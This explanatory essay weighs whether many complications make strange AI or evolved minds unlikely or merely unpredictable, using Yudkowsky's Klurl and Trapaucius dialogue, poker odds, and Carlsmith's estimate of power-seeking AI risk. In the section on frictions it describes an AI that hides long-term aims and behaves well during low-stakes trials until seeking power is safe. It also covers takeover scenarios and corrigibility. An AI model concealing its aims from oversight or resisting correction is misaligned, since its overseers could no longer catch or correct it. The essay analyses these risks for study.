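# Do many interacting causes make strange outcomes unlikely, or only hard to foresee?

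## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human minds result from mutations accumulated under selection, years of learning, and ideas passed on by other people. AI systems result from several successive stages of training. A *created mind* is one produced by an outside process, whether selection, design or machine training. A *complication* is any further cause that affects how that mind turns out. People disagree about what a large number of complications does to the result. Some think that they mostly cancel out and leave something ordinary, which would make strange minds unlikely. Others think that they only make the result harder to foresee, so anyone hoping for one particular sort of mind probably won't get it. An intermediate position is that the details are unpredictable but broad traits such as kindness may not be.

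People mostly want to foresee a mind's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies to want or do certain things across many situations. A shopper who hands back extra change has done one honest thing. If the same shopper also pays into an unattended honesty box and corrects a tax form in the government's favour, their honesty starts to look like a disposition.

Natural selection shaped the dispositions of animals. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, offspring inherit them, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common over the generations. This process preserves what worked in the conditions animals actually faced, whether or not it will work in later ones.

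A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeatedly picking a likely one. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then train it in further stages to become, say, a helpful assistant.

That training uses gradient descent. A computer measures the model's error on some examples, works out which direction to change each adjustable number to reduce that error, and moves each number slightly in that direction. For a single number *w*, with error *L* and step size *η*, one step replaces *w* with *w* − *η* · (∂*L*/∂*w*), and training repeats this many times.

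Mutations are random with respect to what would help, while a gradient supplies a direction. But both processes work on outward results (offspring in one case, measured error in the other), and they keep whatever inner tendencies produced the good results as a by-product.

### Klurl and Trapaucius

The sharpest recent statement of the disagreement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius", a dialogue of some 23,000 words. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. He suggested that readers take the dialogue as nonfiction inside a fictional frame. He published it on the forum LessWrong, whose index page *Dialogue (format)* dates it to 26 October 2025. The characters' names play on Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot inventors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*.

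Klurl and Trapaucius are machines who build marvels for hire. Long ago, on a dull planet, Trapaucius released the simplest self-copying chemical he could design, to see whether living things could arise there and eventually build machines. When he checked again, 20,000 years before the story opens, he found animals chipping stone into handaxes and carving bows. Klurl is alarmed to hear this, and the two set off to investigate. On the way, they argue about whether the ship should arrive with its expensive shields up.

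That depends on what the "fleshlings" will want. Machine parents in this world build their children to accept correction from whoever made them, even correction of their goals. The story calls this "korrigibility", which is close to *corrigibility*, the AI safety term for a system's willingness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. Trapaucius expects the fleshlings to be korrigible too. He thinks that because he is their ultimate ancestor, they will let him rewrite their preferences and then hand over their precious metals. His evidence is that he saw young fleshlings obey their parents some of the time. Klurl answers that many other inner arrangements would produce the same behavior, such as a mixture of "love", "imitation" and "respect", and that none of these need extend to a metal stranger who claims to be their ancestor.

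Trapaucius then brings in complications. Evolution can only take small steps from designs that already work, he says, and perhaps that favours korrigibility. Fleshlings also pass ideas to each other by speech, and perhaps that favours it too, though he admits that he has no argument for this yet and only expects to think of one. He finally argues that so many complications "cannot help but produce normal outcomes", because nobody can predict in detail how they work, and so they will upset any elaborate story in which the fleshlings refuse him. Klurl says that he would count the same complications in favour of his own view. The two agree that there are many causes, and Klurl repeatedly concedes that some of them push toward deference, but they disagree about what follows from there being so many.

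Yudkowsky has said outside the fiction that he sides with Klurl. The same two machines open the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, and an online supplement to the book discusses them directly. The supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, argues that anyone trying to guess the eventual values of apes on the savannah would have to foresee that the apes will form societies and argue about morals, and also how those arguments will go. It adds that these cultural accidents, on top of the biological ones, "sap away a bit more of the hope" that humanity can safely rush into building superintelligence.

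So Trapaucius is a comic foil. He is sipping an experimental intoxicant, and the share of the metals that he expects rises from half to two-thirds, then three-quarters, then nine-tenths as the argument goes against him. Refuting him shows very little about whether his conclusion is false, and a fair test needs people who reached a similar conclusion through better reasoning. Klurl's good guesses should also count for less, because the planet turns out to be Earth. Yudkowsky knew how humans turned out, so he could give Klurl "love" and "respect" as hypothetical examples that would prove correct. The plot is no evidence either way, though the arguments may still be good.

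### Fine and coarse forecasts

Trapaucius infers that because nobody can predict an outcome in detail, it will turn out normal. This inference is sometimes sound, and poker illustrates when it is.

A player receives five cards from a deck of 52. There are (52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48) / 120 = 2,598,960 possible hands, where dividing by 120 removes the different orders in which the same five cards can arrive. If the shuffle was fair, all of these hands are equally likely, so a prediction of the exact hand is almost certain to be wrong. But without knowing anything more about the cards, the player can be almost certain that the hand won't be a royal flush (the ace, king, queen, jack and ten of one suit), because only 4 of the 2,598,960 hands are.

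| Forecast | Hands that fit | How often it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| One exact hand | 1 | 0.00004% |
| A royal flush | 4 | 0.00015% |
| Five cards of one suit | 5,148 | 0.2% |
| One pair, or nothing at all | 2,400,780 | 92.4% |
| Anything except a royal flush | 2,598,956 | 99.9998% |

A *fine forecast* predicts the exact outcome, while a *coarse forecast* predicts only that the outcome will fall in some broad class. The *target* is the class of outcomes someone hopes for or predicts, and it may be as narrow as the first row of the table or as broad as the last.

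These ideas show the gap in Trapaucius's inference. Not knowing the details counts against a royal flush, but it counts just as heavily against any other set of four hands, including the player's four favourites. A fair deal will very probably be "normal" if the word means one pair or nothing, but very probably won't be if it means the player's favourite hand. The inference therefore depends on how much of the space of outcomes "normal" covers, and Trapaucius uses the word for an outcome in which an entire species lets a visitor rewrite its goals. Klurl thinks this is a tiny part of that space. The poker example can't settle whether he is right, because nobody can count possible minds the way we can count poker hands.

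Counting possibilities is also not enough to judge how likely an outcome is, because a class of outcomes can make up almost none of the possibilities and still be safe to predict. Klurl's example is a space station. Clients who hire the two machines can predict that visitors will like the station and that it will not fling its passengers into a nearby sun, even though they cannot predict where any arch, pipe or tile will go. Nearly all the ways to arrange a heap of titanium are useless as space stations, but the forecast comes true every time because skilled builders do the arranging.

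### Starting measures and filters

Two further ideas distinguish the fair deal from the space station. The first, the *starting measure*, is the set of probabilities someone gives to the possible outcomes before counting any known pressure on them. A sensible starting measure for the day of the week a stranger was born is one-seventh for each day. For poker, it is one in 2,598,960 for each hand.

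For minds the choice is much harder, and it is easy to bias the answer without noticing. Late in the dialogue, Trapaucius professes humble ignorance about how much of their metal the fleshlings will give him. It might be all of it, 99.9%, 99.8%, and so on down to 90.1%, or it might be nothing. If he spreads belief evenly over that list, "nothing" gets about a 1% chance, only because he listed a hundred generous outcomes and one refusal. Klurl's remedy is to spread one's ignorance over something more basic than a list of results one has already thought of. For fleshlings, that would be the possible gene sequences and the brain wiring each would produce. This is better advice than Trapaucius's, but it doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can list those sequences and check which minds they yield. Two careful people may therefore still start from different measures.

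A *filter* is a pressure that makes some outcomes more likely relative to others. A supermarket buyer who rejects crooked carrots makes straight carrots more common on the shelf but has little effect on their flavour. The skilled builders of the space station are an extremely strong filter.

A filter can make an outcome more likely and still leave it very unlikely. Suppose a dealer throws back every poker hand that doesn't contain a pair or better. The dealer never throws back a royal flush, so the rule improves the odds of one from 1 in 649,740 to 1 in 324,105. A much stricter rule, which keeps only hands with all five cards in one suit, improves them to 1 in 1,287. Under either rule, it would still be foolish to bet on a royal flush at even money. Klurl keeps objecting, sometimes with numbers, that Trapaucius names filters that favour his side but never asks how strongly they favour it.

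### Three senses of "rare"

"Strange minds are rare" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

It can mean that strange minds are *improbable on the starting measure*. But every exact outcome of a complicated process is improbable in this sense. The two of clubs, five of diamonds, nine of spades, jack of hearts and king of clubs make a worthless hand, which is exactly as improbable as the royal flush in spades, though players remember only the flush. To call strange minds improbable in a way that sets them apart, one has to say which minds count as strange and how much of the measure they hold as a class.

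"Unlikely" can also mean *infrequent in repeated trials*, so that few runs of the process would end in a strange mind. This frequency need not match the starting measure. Royal flushes are a tiny share of possible poker hands, but a card sharp who stacks the deck can deal them all evening. Frequencies depend on the process that runs, including its filters, and we learn them by watching many runs. We know of only one run of the evolution of intelligent life, so the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's question about replaying the history of life remains hard to answer.

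"Strange" can also mean *unlike what we are used to*. British drivers find it odd to drive on the right, though most of the world's drivers do it every day. Trapaucius considers love and respect for particular individuals strange and weird emotions, and korrigibility the plain default. Human readers will see it the other way round. Korrigibility feels simple to him partly because his language has a one-syllable word for it and his mind treats it as a switch, on or off. Klurl asks him to look at the many kilobytes of code and data that the switch controls. How familiar a trait feels depends on the observer's upbringing, and another process that makes minds may have no simple way to produce that trait.

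Trapaucius slides from this third sense to the second. Because his own life has held few surprises, he expects none from the fleshlings. When he rolls across a room he reaches the other side, his meals go where they should, and his payments arrive. Past regularity can be evidence, but only where its cause is still at work. Klurl replies that the comforts of machine life depend on stable atoms and competent designers, and that no one designed the fleshlings' brains.

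### Contingency and convergence

*Contingency* means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. For example, two people miss the same bus, start talking at the stop, and later marry and have children. If either had walked a little faster, those children would not exist. *Convergence* means that different starting points or routes lead to similar outcomes, as when commuters from a dozen suburbs all end up on the only bridge over the river.

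*Human Values Are Contingent* gives the example of someone who has studied biological arms closely but never seen a robot arm. That person might expect any working arm to have soft skin and a blood supply, since every known arm has them, presumably for good reasons. The reasons are good, but they mostly concern what is easy to evolve, and a metal arm powered by electricity can reach and grip without skin or blood. So a coarse forecast, that an arm built for lifting can lift things, holds for robot arms too, while a finer forecast about blood does not.

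Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about whether a disposition like kindness resembles the gripping or the blood. Counting the causes involved does not settle this, because added causes can lead different histories to the same outcome or nearly identical histories to very different outcomes.

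## The view that many complications favour ordinary outcomes

Trapaucius tells Klurl that life is full of complications, and that even if Klurl is right 90% of the time, he is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. This argument starts from correct arithmetic. Suppose Klurl's case rests on ten independent claims, meaning that the truth of one gives no information about the others, and each has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. So a ten-step story about how the fleshlings will turn out is probably wrong about at least one step, even though each step is likely to be right.

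From this Trapaucius concludes that the fleshlings will give him their metals. Klurl compares him to a child who refuses to clean its room on the grounds that reality is complicated and any one of its complications might get the room cleaned anyway. Trapaucius defends the child. He says the galaxy contains countless buyers and sellers, any of whom might pay for the cleaning, so a full explanation of why the room is still dirty would have to account for them all. Klurl agrees but points out that the room is still dirty. A complication helps the child only if it favours a clean room and outweighs the causes that favour other outcomes.

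The other 65% covers every world in which Klurl got some step wrong. In a few of those worlds the fleshlings are korrigible. In others they refuse Trapaucius for a reason Klurl never thought of, or they died out long before he came back. Klurl's example is a little convenient, though, because we have all seen what happens to a bedroom that nobody cleans, and we have no such experience with new kinds of mind. People who argue seriously about AI disagree about whether a good outcome takes work, like a clean room, or happens by itself, like a dirty one.

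### Carlsmith's six premises

A more careful version of the argument breaks one bad scenario into steps, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He considered AI systems with three properties: they beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would affect those plans. He asked how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

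| What has to happen by 2070 | Probability, if everything above it happens | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
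| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six probabilities is tiny, and only the third and fifth are below one half, but their product is about 5%. This is why a long story can be unlikely even when every step feels convincing.

Carlsmith shares some of the intuition behind the complications view. He writes that his whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he expects such visions of the future to be generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them considered. He also worries about a bias in the other direction, since most of the people he talks to about AI risk are already worried about it.

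He still called a 5% chance of permanent human disempowerment disturbingly high, and in May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he used low and high values for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

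### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates of this kind tend to be too low, and he calls the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided Trump's path into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. One upset doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since 2% events do happen, but Yudkowsky had a specific objection to the method, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

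The correct rule for three steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

So the probability given to a late step should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead judged the later stages by his original view of Trump's strength. A candidate who has survived five stages that were supposed to eliminate him is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, and his chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%. The same applies to Carlsmith's premises. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, that is evidence about how well people control them, and the probability of the next premise should reflect it.

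Another source of error is that people dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any single step can't give more than 26% to a six-step story or 11% to a ten-step one, whatever the story is about. A person could therefore make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into more steps.

Carlsmith knew of these objections. He rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he had grown used to his original numbers. He also pointed out that if a catastrophe requires six things to happen, an argument that mentions only three can make it look more likely than it is. We therefore can't conclude that an estimate is too low just by counting its steps, and have to examine the probabilities assigned to them.

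He also accepted the objection that a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if some of his premises were false. Somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system lacking one of his three properties might seek power anyway. His figure is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. He thought these other cases might add a percentage point or two.

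### Many routes to the same place

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks that the other cases add far more than that. He believes that humanity will survive only if many things go right, and he complained in 2022 that people kept taking him to believe that catastrophe was what required an unlikely series of events. In his view, researchers would have to foresee every lethal technical problem in time to solve it, and the organization with the most advanced AI would have to tell a real solution from a fake one, probably under severe time pressure. Governments would also have to avoid obstructing anyone trying to prevent a disaster. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

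Soares and Carlsmith both reason that an outcome is unlikely if many things must happen for it to occur. Carlsmith applies this to catastrophe and Soares applies it to survival, so they reach opposite conclusions. If we know only that the future depends on many things, we can't choose between those conclusions.

An outcome can be likely even when every story of how it comes about is unlikely. As a made-up example, suppose that five different stories lead to the same outcome, and that each independently has a 35% chance of coming true, like the ten-step story earlier. The chance that all five fail is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so the outcome has about an 88% chance of happening. A critic who correctly judged each story improbable could therefore wrongly conclude that the outcome was improbable too.

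The result in that example depends heavily on the stories being independent. Suppose all five need one shared premise, which has only a 50% chance of being true. Then the total probability can't exceed 50%, however many stories there are. If each story still has a 35% chance overall, it has a 70% chance when the premise holds. Five such stories make the outcome nearly certain in that case, which brings the total to 49.9%. A sixth or seventh story would add almost nothing, so it would be more useful to argue about the premise.

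Soares concedes that his requirements are correlated, since a civilization able to meet one of them is more likely to meet the rest. He says that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he doesn't think that chance is very large, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence.

His list also depends on an unlisted premise, that a badly aligned AI could defeat everybody who tried to stop it. Anyone who gave that premise a probability of 40%, as Carlsmith did for the closest premise in his own argument, could not put the risk of ruin from such an AI above 40%. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, supports the premise by arguing that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages,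 such as speed or mathematical ability. This is another many-routes argument, and its routes also share a premise, that skill at science and engineering would turn into power over people fairly quickly. Carlsmith notes that some science needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time however clever the scientist is.

Many-routes arguments can go wrong in the same way as many-step ones, but in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people find middling probabilities reasonable, so an author can assign slightly wrong ones to many events without anyone objecting. Small overestimates for each route inflate the total probability, just as small underestimates for each required step shrink it. Someone who gives five independent routes 35% each, when the right figure is 10%, will calculate an 88% risk when the true risk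 is 41%.

The routes may also be connected by how people respond to them. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that preventing one way AI could go badly can make another worse. Restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties may reduce some dangers, but it could also help a small group gain too much power. Spreading the models widely may make that less likely but increase the other dangers. If people can only block one route by widening another, they may prevent the most frightening scenario without reducing the total risk by much.

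### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that this sort of reasoning can lead to useful conclusions. He made his case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which he published on the blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023. The Free Press later reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

Cowen argues from history. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would do. It enabled the scientific revolution, and he also links it to the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. He considers all specific scenarios pretty unlikely, and existential risk one distant possibility among many.

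He thinks people who argue about the subject grow gloomier because stories of destruction are easier to tell. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything is destroyed can be short. A story in which society adapts and holds together involves millions of people making adjustments that nobody can list in advance. The gloomy story will therefore sound better in an argument, whether or not it is more likely. This is a fair warning to anyone who finds Soares's account persuasive mainly because no equally crisp account of survival is available, but it isn't evidence about how likely either ending is.

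Cowen expects AI to overturn most existing arrangements, so he isn't forecasting an ordinary future. He thinks it will do a lot of harm along the way but considerably more good. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He argues for going ahead on the grounds that the unusual calm most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so standing still isn't an option. He is more dismissive of catastrophe. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as never having been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world, and the description of EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives his view that the worriers need to make a more convincing case.

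The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he named this reasoning the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, in which someone says that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander couldn't tell which better argument Cowen had in mind, so he tried three. We can test all three on the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, about which we would be as uncertain as about anything.

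Cowen may mean that hardly anything ever kills off humanity, so we should start from a very low base rate. But Alexander points out that the rate depends on what we count. By his count, none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, but in all of the roughly dozen cases where a species gave rise to a more intelligent successor, the successor wiped out its predecessor. These figures are rough, and the history behind the second is open to dispute. Even so, anyone who argues from a base rate has to defend their choice of comparison, and Cowen's essay uses inventions without explaining why.

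Perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, so it has a 1% chance. The aliens might instead want to study us, convert us, buy some uranium, or settle on Venus. Alexander objects that the possibilities aren't equally specific or equally likely, and that by that reasoning he could halve the estimated risk by thinking of another hundred harmless stories. Trapaucius made the same mistake with his hundred grades of generosity. The argument also treats extinction as a single scenario, when many different scenarios could end in it. If a hundred stories were equally likely and thirty of them ended with everyone dead, the risk would be 30%.

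The remaining possibility is that a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander compares this to early claims, made before anyone had done a study, that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people.

The second reading seems closest to Cowen's words, and there is a good reply to it. His claim that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad" is itself a coarse forecast, made with some confidence. If he can make it without knowing the details, then not knowing them doesn't rule out an equally coarse forecast of disaster. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, who is optimistic about alignment, made the related point that engineers can often say a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear energy will do to society over the next century.

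Alexander can't derive starting probabilities from ignorance alone any more than Cowen can. His alternative is to give 50% to any statement we are totally uncertain about, such as that "bloxors" are "greeblic". But if we did the same for the claims that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will change very little, the probabilities would be inconsistent, since at most one of the claims can be true. Alexander seems to recognize this, because his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 33%, which he says came from thinking about the question at length.

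### Frictions that push the same way

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a better reason to expect ordinary results, because they explain what the complications do. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) separates the invention of a new AI method from the products built with it, and from the much slower process of organizations learning to use those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Laws, liability, training and habit slow adoption further, especially in fields like medicine where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system will have to work well where little is at stake before people trust it with something important, so a badly behaved one will usually fail early.

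Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike Trapaucius, name particular complications and argue that nearly all of them slow change, so their case doesn't depend on unrelated causes cancelling out. Researchers can also check it by tracking how quickly organizations adopt new systems and how much they let those systems do unsupervised.

They use "normal" broadly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in a follow-up guide later in 2025 they explained that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They then wrote a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI progress becoming explosive within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if developers built and deployed a sufficiently general and capable system in the near future. So the thesis covers AI up to some level of ability, and much of the remaining dispute is about when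 or whether systems will pass it.

Carlsmith provides some support for the idea that societies correct themselves. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have mostly avoided human cloning. He says that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear weapons in more hands than the world had by 2021. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people will then contain the damage and tighten the rules.

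He also describes how this could fail. Correction takes time, and there will be less time for it if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Anyone who waits for the safer version is at a competitive disadvantage. A system with long-term aims of its own might behave well for years after release, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught. Such a system would pass every low-stakes trial that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, so frictions, which are good at filtering out systems that misbehave early, would be much less effective against it.

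### Where the other 95% goes

If Carlsmith's original numbers are exactly right, there is about a 95% chance that his story does not happen. That is not necessarily a 95% chance that things turn out normally. We can check this against his table, which lists the premises separately, because the story can fail at any one of them.

In 35% of cases, nobody can build the systems by 2070, so the question remains open after that date. In another 13%, the systems are feasible but people have no strong reason to build them. In 31%, people do have strong reasons, and safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones. In 7%, safe systems are much harder to build, but no trillion-dollar disaster follows. In 8%, power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, but people stop it before it takes over. Few people would call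 that last group ordinary, and it is larger than the 5% in which the catastrophe happens.

The complications view shows that a long, detailed scenario is usually improbable, and that people who find one vivid should lower their confidence in it. The probability they take away from that scenario goes to all the other ways things could happen, some uneventful and some worse than the original. Showing that the outcome will be ordinary requires knowing how most of those alternatives end, which takes an argument about what particular causes do, like Narayanan and Kapoor's.

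The gap is even wider for a forecast about minds. Most of Carlsmith's premises concern money, competition and how well people respond to trouble, and a strange mind can exist without any of these going badly. On his original numbers, there is about a 21% chance that the systems are feasible, that people want them, and that ones prone to seek power are much easier to build than safe ones. That is four times the chance of the catastrophe.

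## The view that outcomes spread out and narrow targets are missed

Klurl agrees with Trapaucius that many causes shaped the fleshlings and that some of them pushed toward korrigibility, but he still expects the fleshlings to refuse. He thinks the outcome depends on how hard those causes pushed and how many other kinds of mind could have resulted from them just as easily. Late in the argument on the ship, he puts this in terms of probabilities.

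He starts with a space of possibilities, which for fleshlings is the set of possible gene sequences and the brain wiring each would produce. He assigns starting probabilities across that space, then applies the filters in turn. One filter is how easily blind mutation can reach a design from designs that already work. Another is whether young fleshlings with that design would depend on their parents enough to survive childhood. Finally, he compares the probability left on the target with the probability left on all the other designs that passed the filters.

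Trapaucius compares korrigible fleshlings only with fleshlings that ignore their parents, or with random noise, and korrigibility easily does better than both. But a fleshling moved by some mixture of love, imitation and respect would survive childhood too. Klurl asks how korrigibility compares with alternatives like that one, and how many of them there are.

### Ten to one against a thousand

Suppose the target has *n* competitors, all equally likely, and the filters make the target *r* times as likely as each of them. Its probability is then

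P = *r* / (*r* + *n*).

Klurl gives two examples, which are the top and bottom rows of this table. The rows between them use the same formula.

| Target's advantage over each competitor | Competitors | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 trillion to 1 | 10 | 99.999999999% |

Even though the target in the top row is ten times as likely as any other outcome, it does not happen 99 times out of 100.

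The middle rows show how complications could support Trapaucius's argument. The advantages from independent filters multiply, so three filters that each favour korrigibility by 10 to 1 would bring it to even odds, and five would make it 99% likely. Many complications can therefore make a narrow outcome almost certain, but only if they all favour that outcome and test different things. A second supermarket buyer who rejects crooked carrots adds little if the first has already caught them. When Trapaucius brings up speech as a further influence on the fleshlings, he can't yet say whether it makes korrigibility more or less likely.

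The answer also depends on how broad the target is. If a hundred varieties of korrigibility would all suit Trapaucius, and each has the 10 to 1 advantage, their combined chance is 50% instead of 1%. Trapaucius himself suggests that many near-korrigible minds would also hand over the metals. Klurl answers by comparing the problem to machines that type at random. Machines that imitate the letter patterns of Shakespeare's plays will reproduce his works enormously faster than machines typing pure noise, but they will still take far longer than the age of the universe. He says this would be true even if they only had to match the plot of one play.

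The line "To be or not to be that is the question" has 39 characters, counting spaces. If a machine is equally likely to type any of 26 letters or a space at each step, its chance of typing the line is about 1 in 10⁵⁶. Suppose that imitating Shakespeare's letter patterns raises the chance of each correct character to 1 in 10. The chance of typing the whole line then rises to 1 in 10³⁹, which is tens of quadrillions of times higher but still negligible.

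However, the task becomes easy if the machine keeps every correct character and retypes only the others. It will then finish in a little over a hundred rounds, even typing at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments like Klurl's to the creationist argument that evolution couldn't have found working proteins because almost none of the possible proteins work. The creationist argument fails because selection keeps partial successes. Klurl does allow for selection, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to him, but it shows that a huge space is no obstacle when each step toward the target is rewarded. His case therefore depends on which traits selection favored. Young fleshlings who listened to their parents survived more often, but obeying a visiting machine never helped fleshlings leave more offspring.

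By contrast, Klurl and Trapaucius hit a narrow target when they design the space station. Klurl says that decent designs are scarcer among arrangements of matter than atoms are in intergalactic space, but the two produce one every time because they check each part against what the clients want. Klurl has this kind of filter in mind when he speaks of a trillion to one.

Trapaucius complains that Klurl can explain away any pleasant fact by saying that "some sort of 'filter' is involved". The worry is reasonable, because anyone can infer a strong filter once they know that things went well. The argument helps with forecasting only if we can judge a filter's strength beforehand. Clients can do this for the station because they know the builders' record, but it is much harder for minds. One LessWrong reader thought that Klurl's talk of filters too weak to single out korrigibility was the best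 statement of the disagreement they had seen, but asked for numbers grounded in reality. The dialogue has no such numbers, since the ten and the thousand are illustrations.

### Is failure the default?

Klurl's conclusion doesn't depend on complications. If we take away every filter, he says, we are left with the space of all possible minds, and only a tiny part of it would obey Trapaucius. He compares this to a young machine learning to roll through a maze. Most sequences of signals to its motors will run it into a wall. It will still hit the wall if it sends a regular sequence like 010101 instead of random signals, because most regular sequences are wrong too. It needs a plan, which is itself a complication. Klurl calls failure the default because only success requires something to be added.

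Trapaucius asks why the same criticism doesn't apply to Klurl, who might also be adding complications until he convinces himself that the fleshlings will refuse. Klurl replies that refusal already covers nearly the whole space of possible outcomes, so he doesn't have to steer the fleshlings toward it.

This argument supports the general forecast that Trapaucius won't get what he wants, but not the forecast of a specific disaster. "The fleshlings will fire nuclear weapons at our ship" is also a narrow target, so we could expect it only if we knew of some filter that favours it. Klurl never claims that an attack is likely. He wants the shields up because a machine that hopes to live for hundreds of millions of years can't keep taking small risks.

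Klurl doesn't discuss it, but uncertainty also weakens his coarse forecast. Suppose the target has a thousand competitors, and we can't tell whether the filters favour it over each one by 10 to 1 or by 100,000 to 1. If we give each possibility a 50% chance, the target's probability is the average of 1% and 99%, which is 50%. We should therefore confidently expect a miss only if we know that the filters are weak.

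Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was writing for people who say that training an AI gives it a reason to have the motives they want, and that gradient descent doesn't pick a mind at random. Another reader responded that one could equally mock someone who fears coherent motives and says that training an AI on long tasks gives it a reason to develop them. Both sides can point to a pressure that favours their view, but neither has measured it.

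### Klurl's lucky guesses

A reader called Veedrac thought the story made Klurl's reasoning look better than it was, and wrote a parody to show how. Two characters are waiting for a device to display a random number, and one is worried that it will be 8,888,888,888. The other says this is very improbable, but gives worse and worse reasons and ends up insisting on 147. The worried one correctly rebuts every reason, and the device then displays 8,888,888,888, even though the rebuttals gave no reason to expect that number.

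Veedrac thought that Klurl was lucky in the same way. Klurl is alarmed by sharpened stones, though beaver dams and spider webs might have seemed just as impressive, and he decides that the trip is urgent when most such trips wouldn't be. He looks wise because the planet turns out to be Earth.

Another reader answered that Klurl offers love and respect as examples of what Trapaucius has no right to rule out, not as predictions, and that using real emotions saves the audience from wondering whether they are possible. The same reader imagined a poker player who needs a royal flush, wishes on a star, and draws a full house. That exact hand was very unlikely, but the moral of the story depends only on the wish failing. Veedrac replied that Klurl also acts on his guesses, so readers will naturally give him credit when they come true.

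A different reader asked how Klurl could have guessed so well if the filters on fleshlings are as weak as he says. His guess, love and respect for parents, is roughly what humans have. The reader also thought this resembles korrigibility closely enough to make korrigibility far less improbable than Klurl suggests, and concluded that both machines were overconfident. Part of the answer is that Yudkowsky already knew how humans turned out. But Klurl also reasons that parents and children share genes and therefore share an interest in the child's survival. This argument goes from a filter to a broad class of outcomes, and it gets the class about right. Other broad traits, such as kindness, may or may not be predictable in the same way.

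An outcome might also partly hit the target. One commenter pointed out that if a robot arrived on Earth, claimed to be our creator, and asked for a tenth of our iridium and some changes to our values, it would get some iridium, and some people would volunteer for the changes. That result would disappoint Trapaucius, but it would give him part of what he wanted.

### Three answers to one question about a circle

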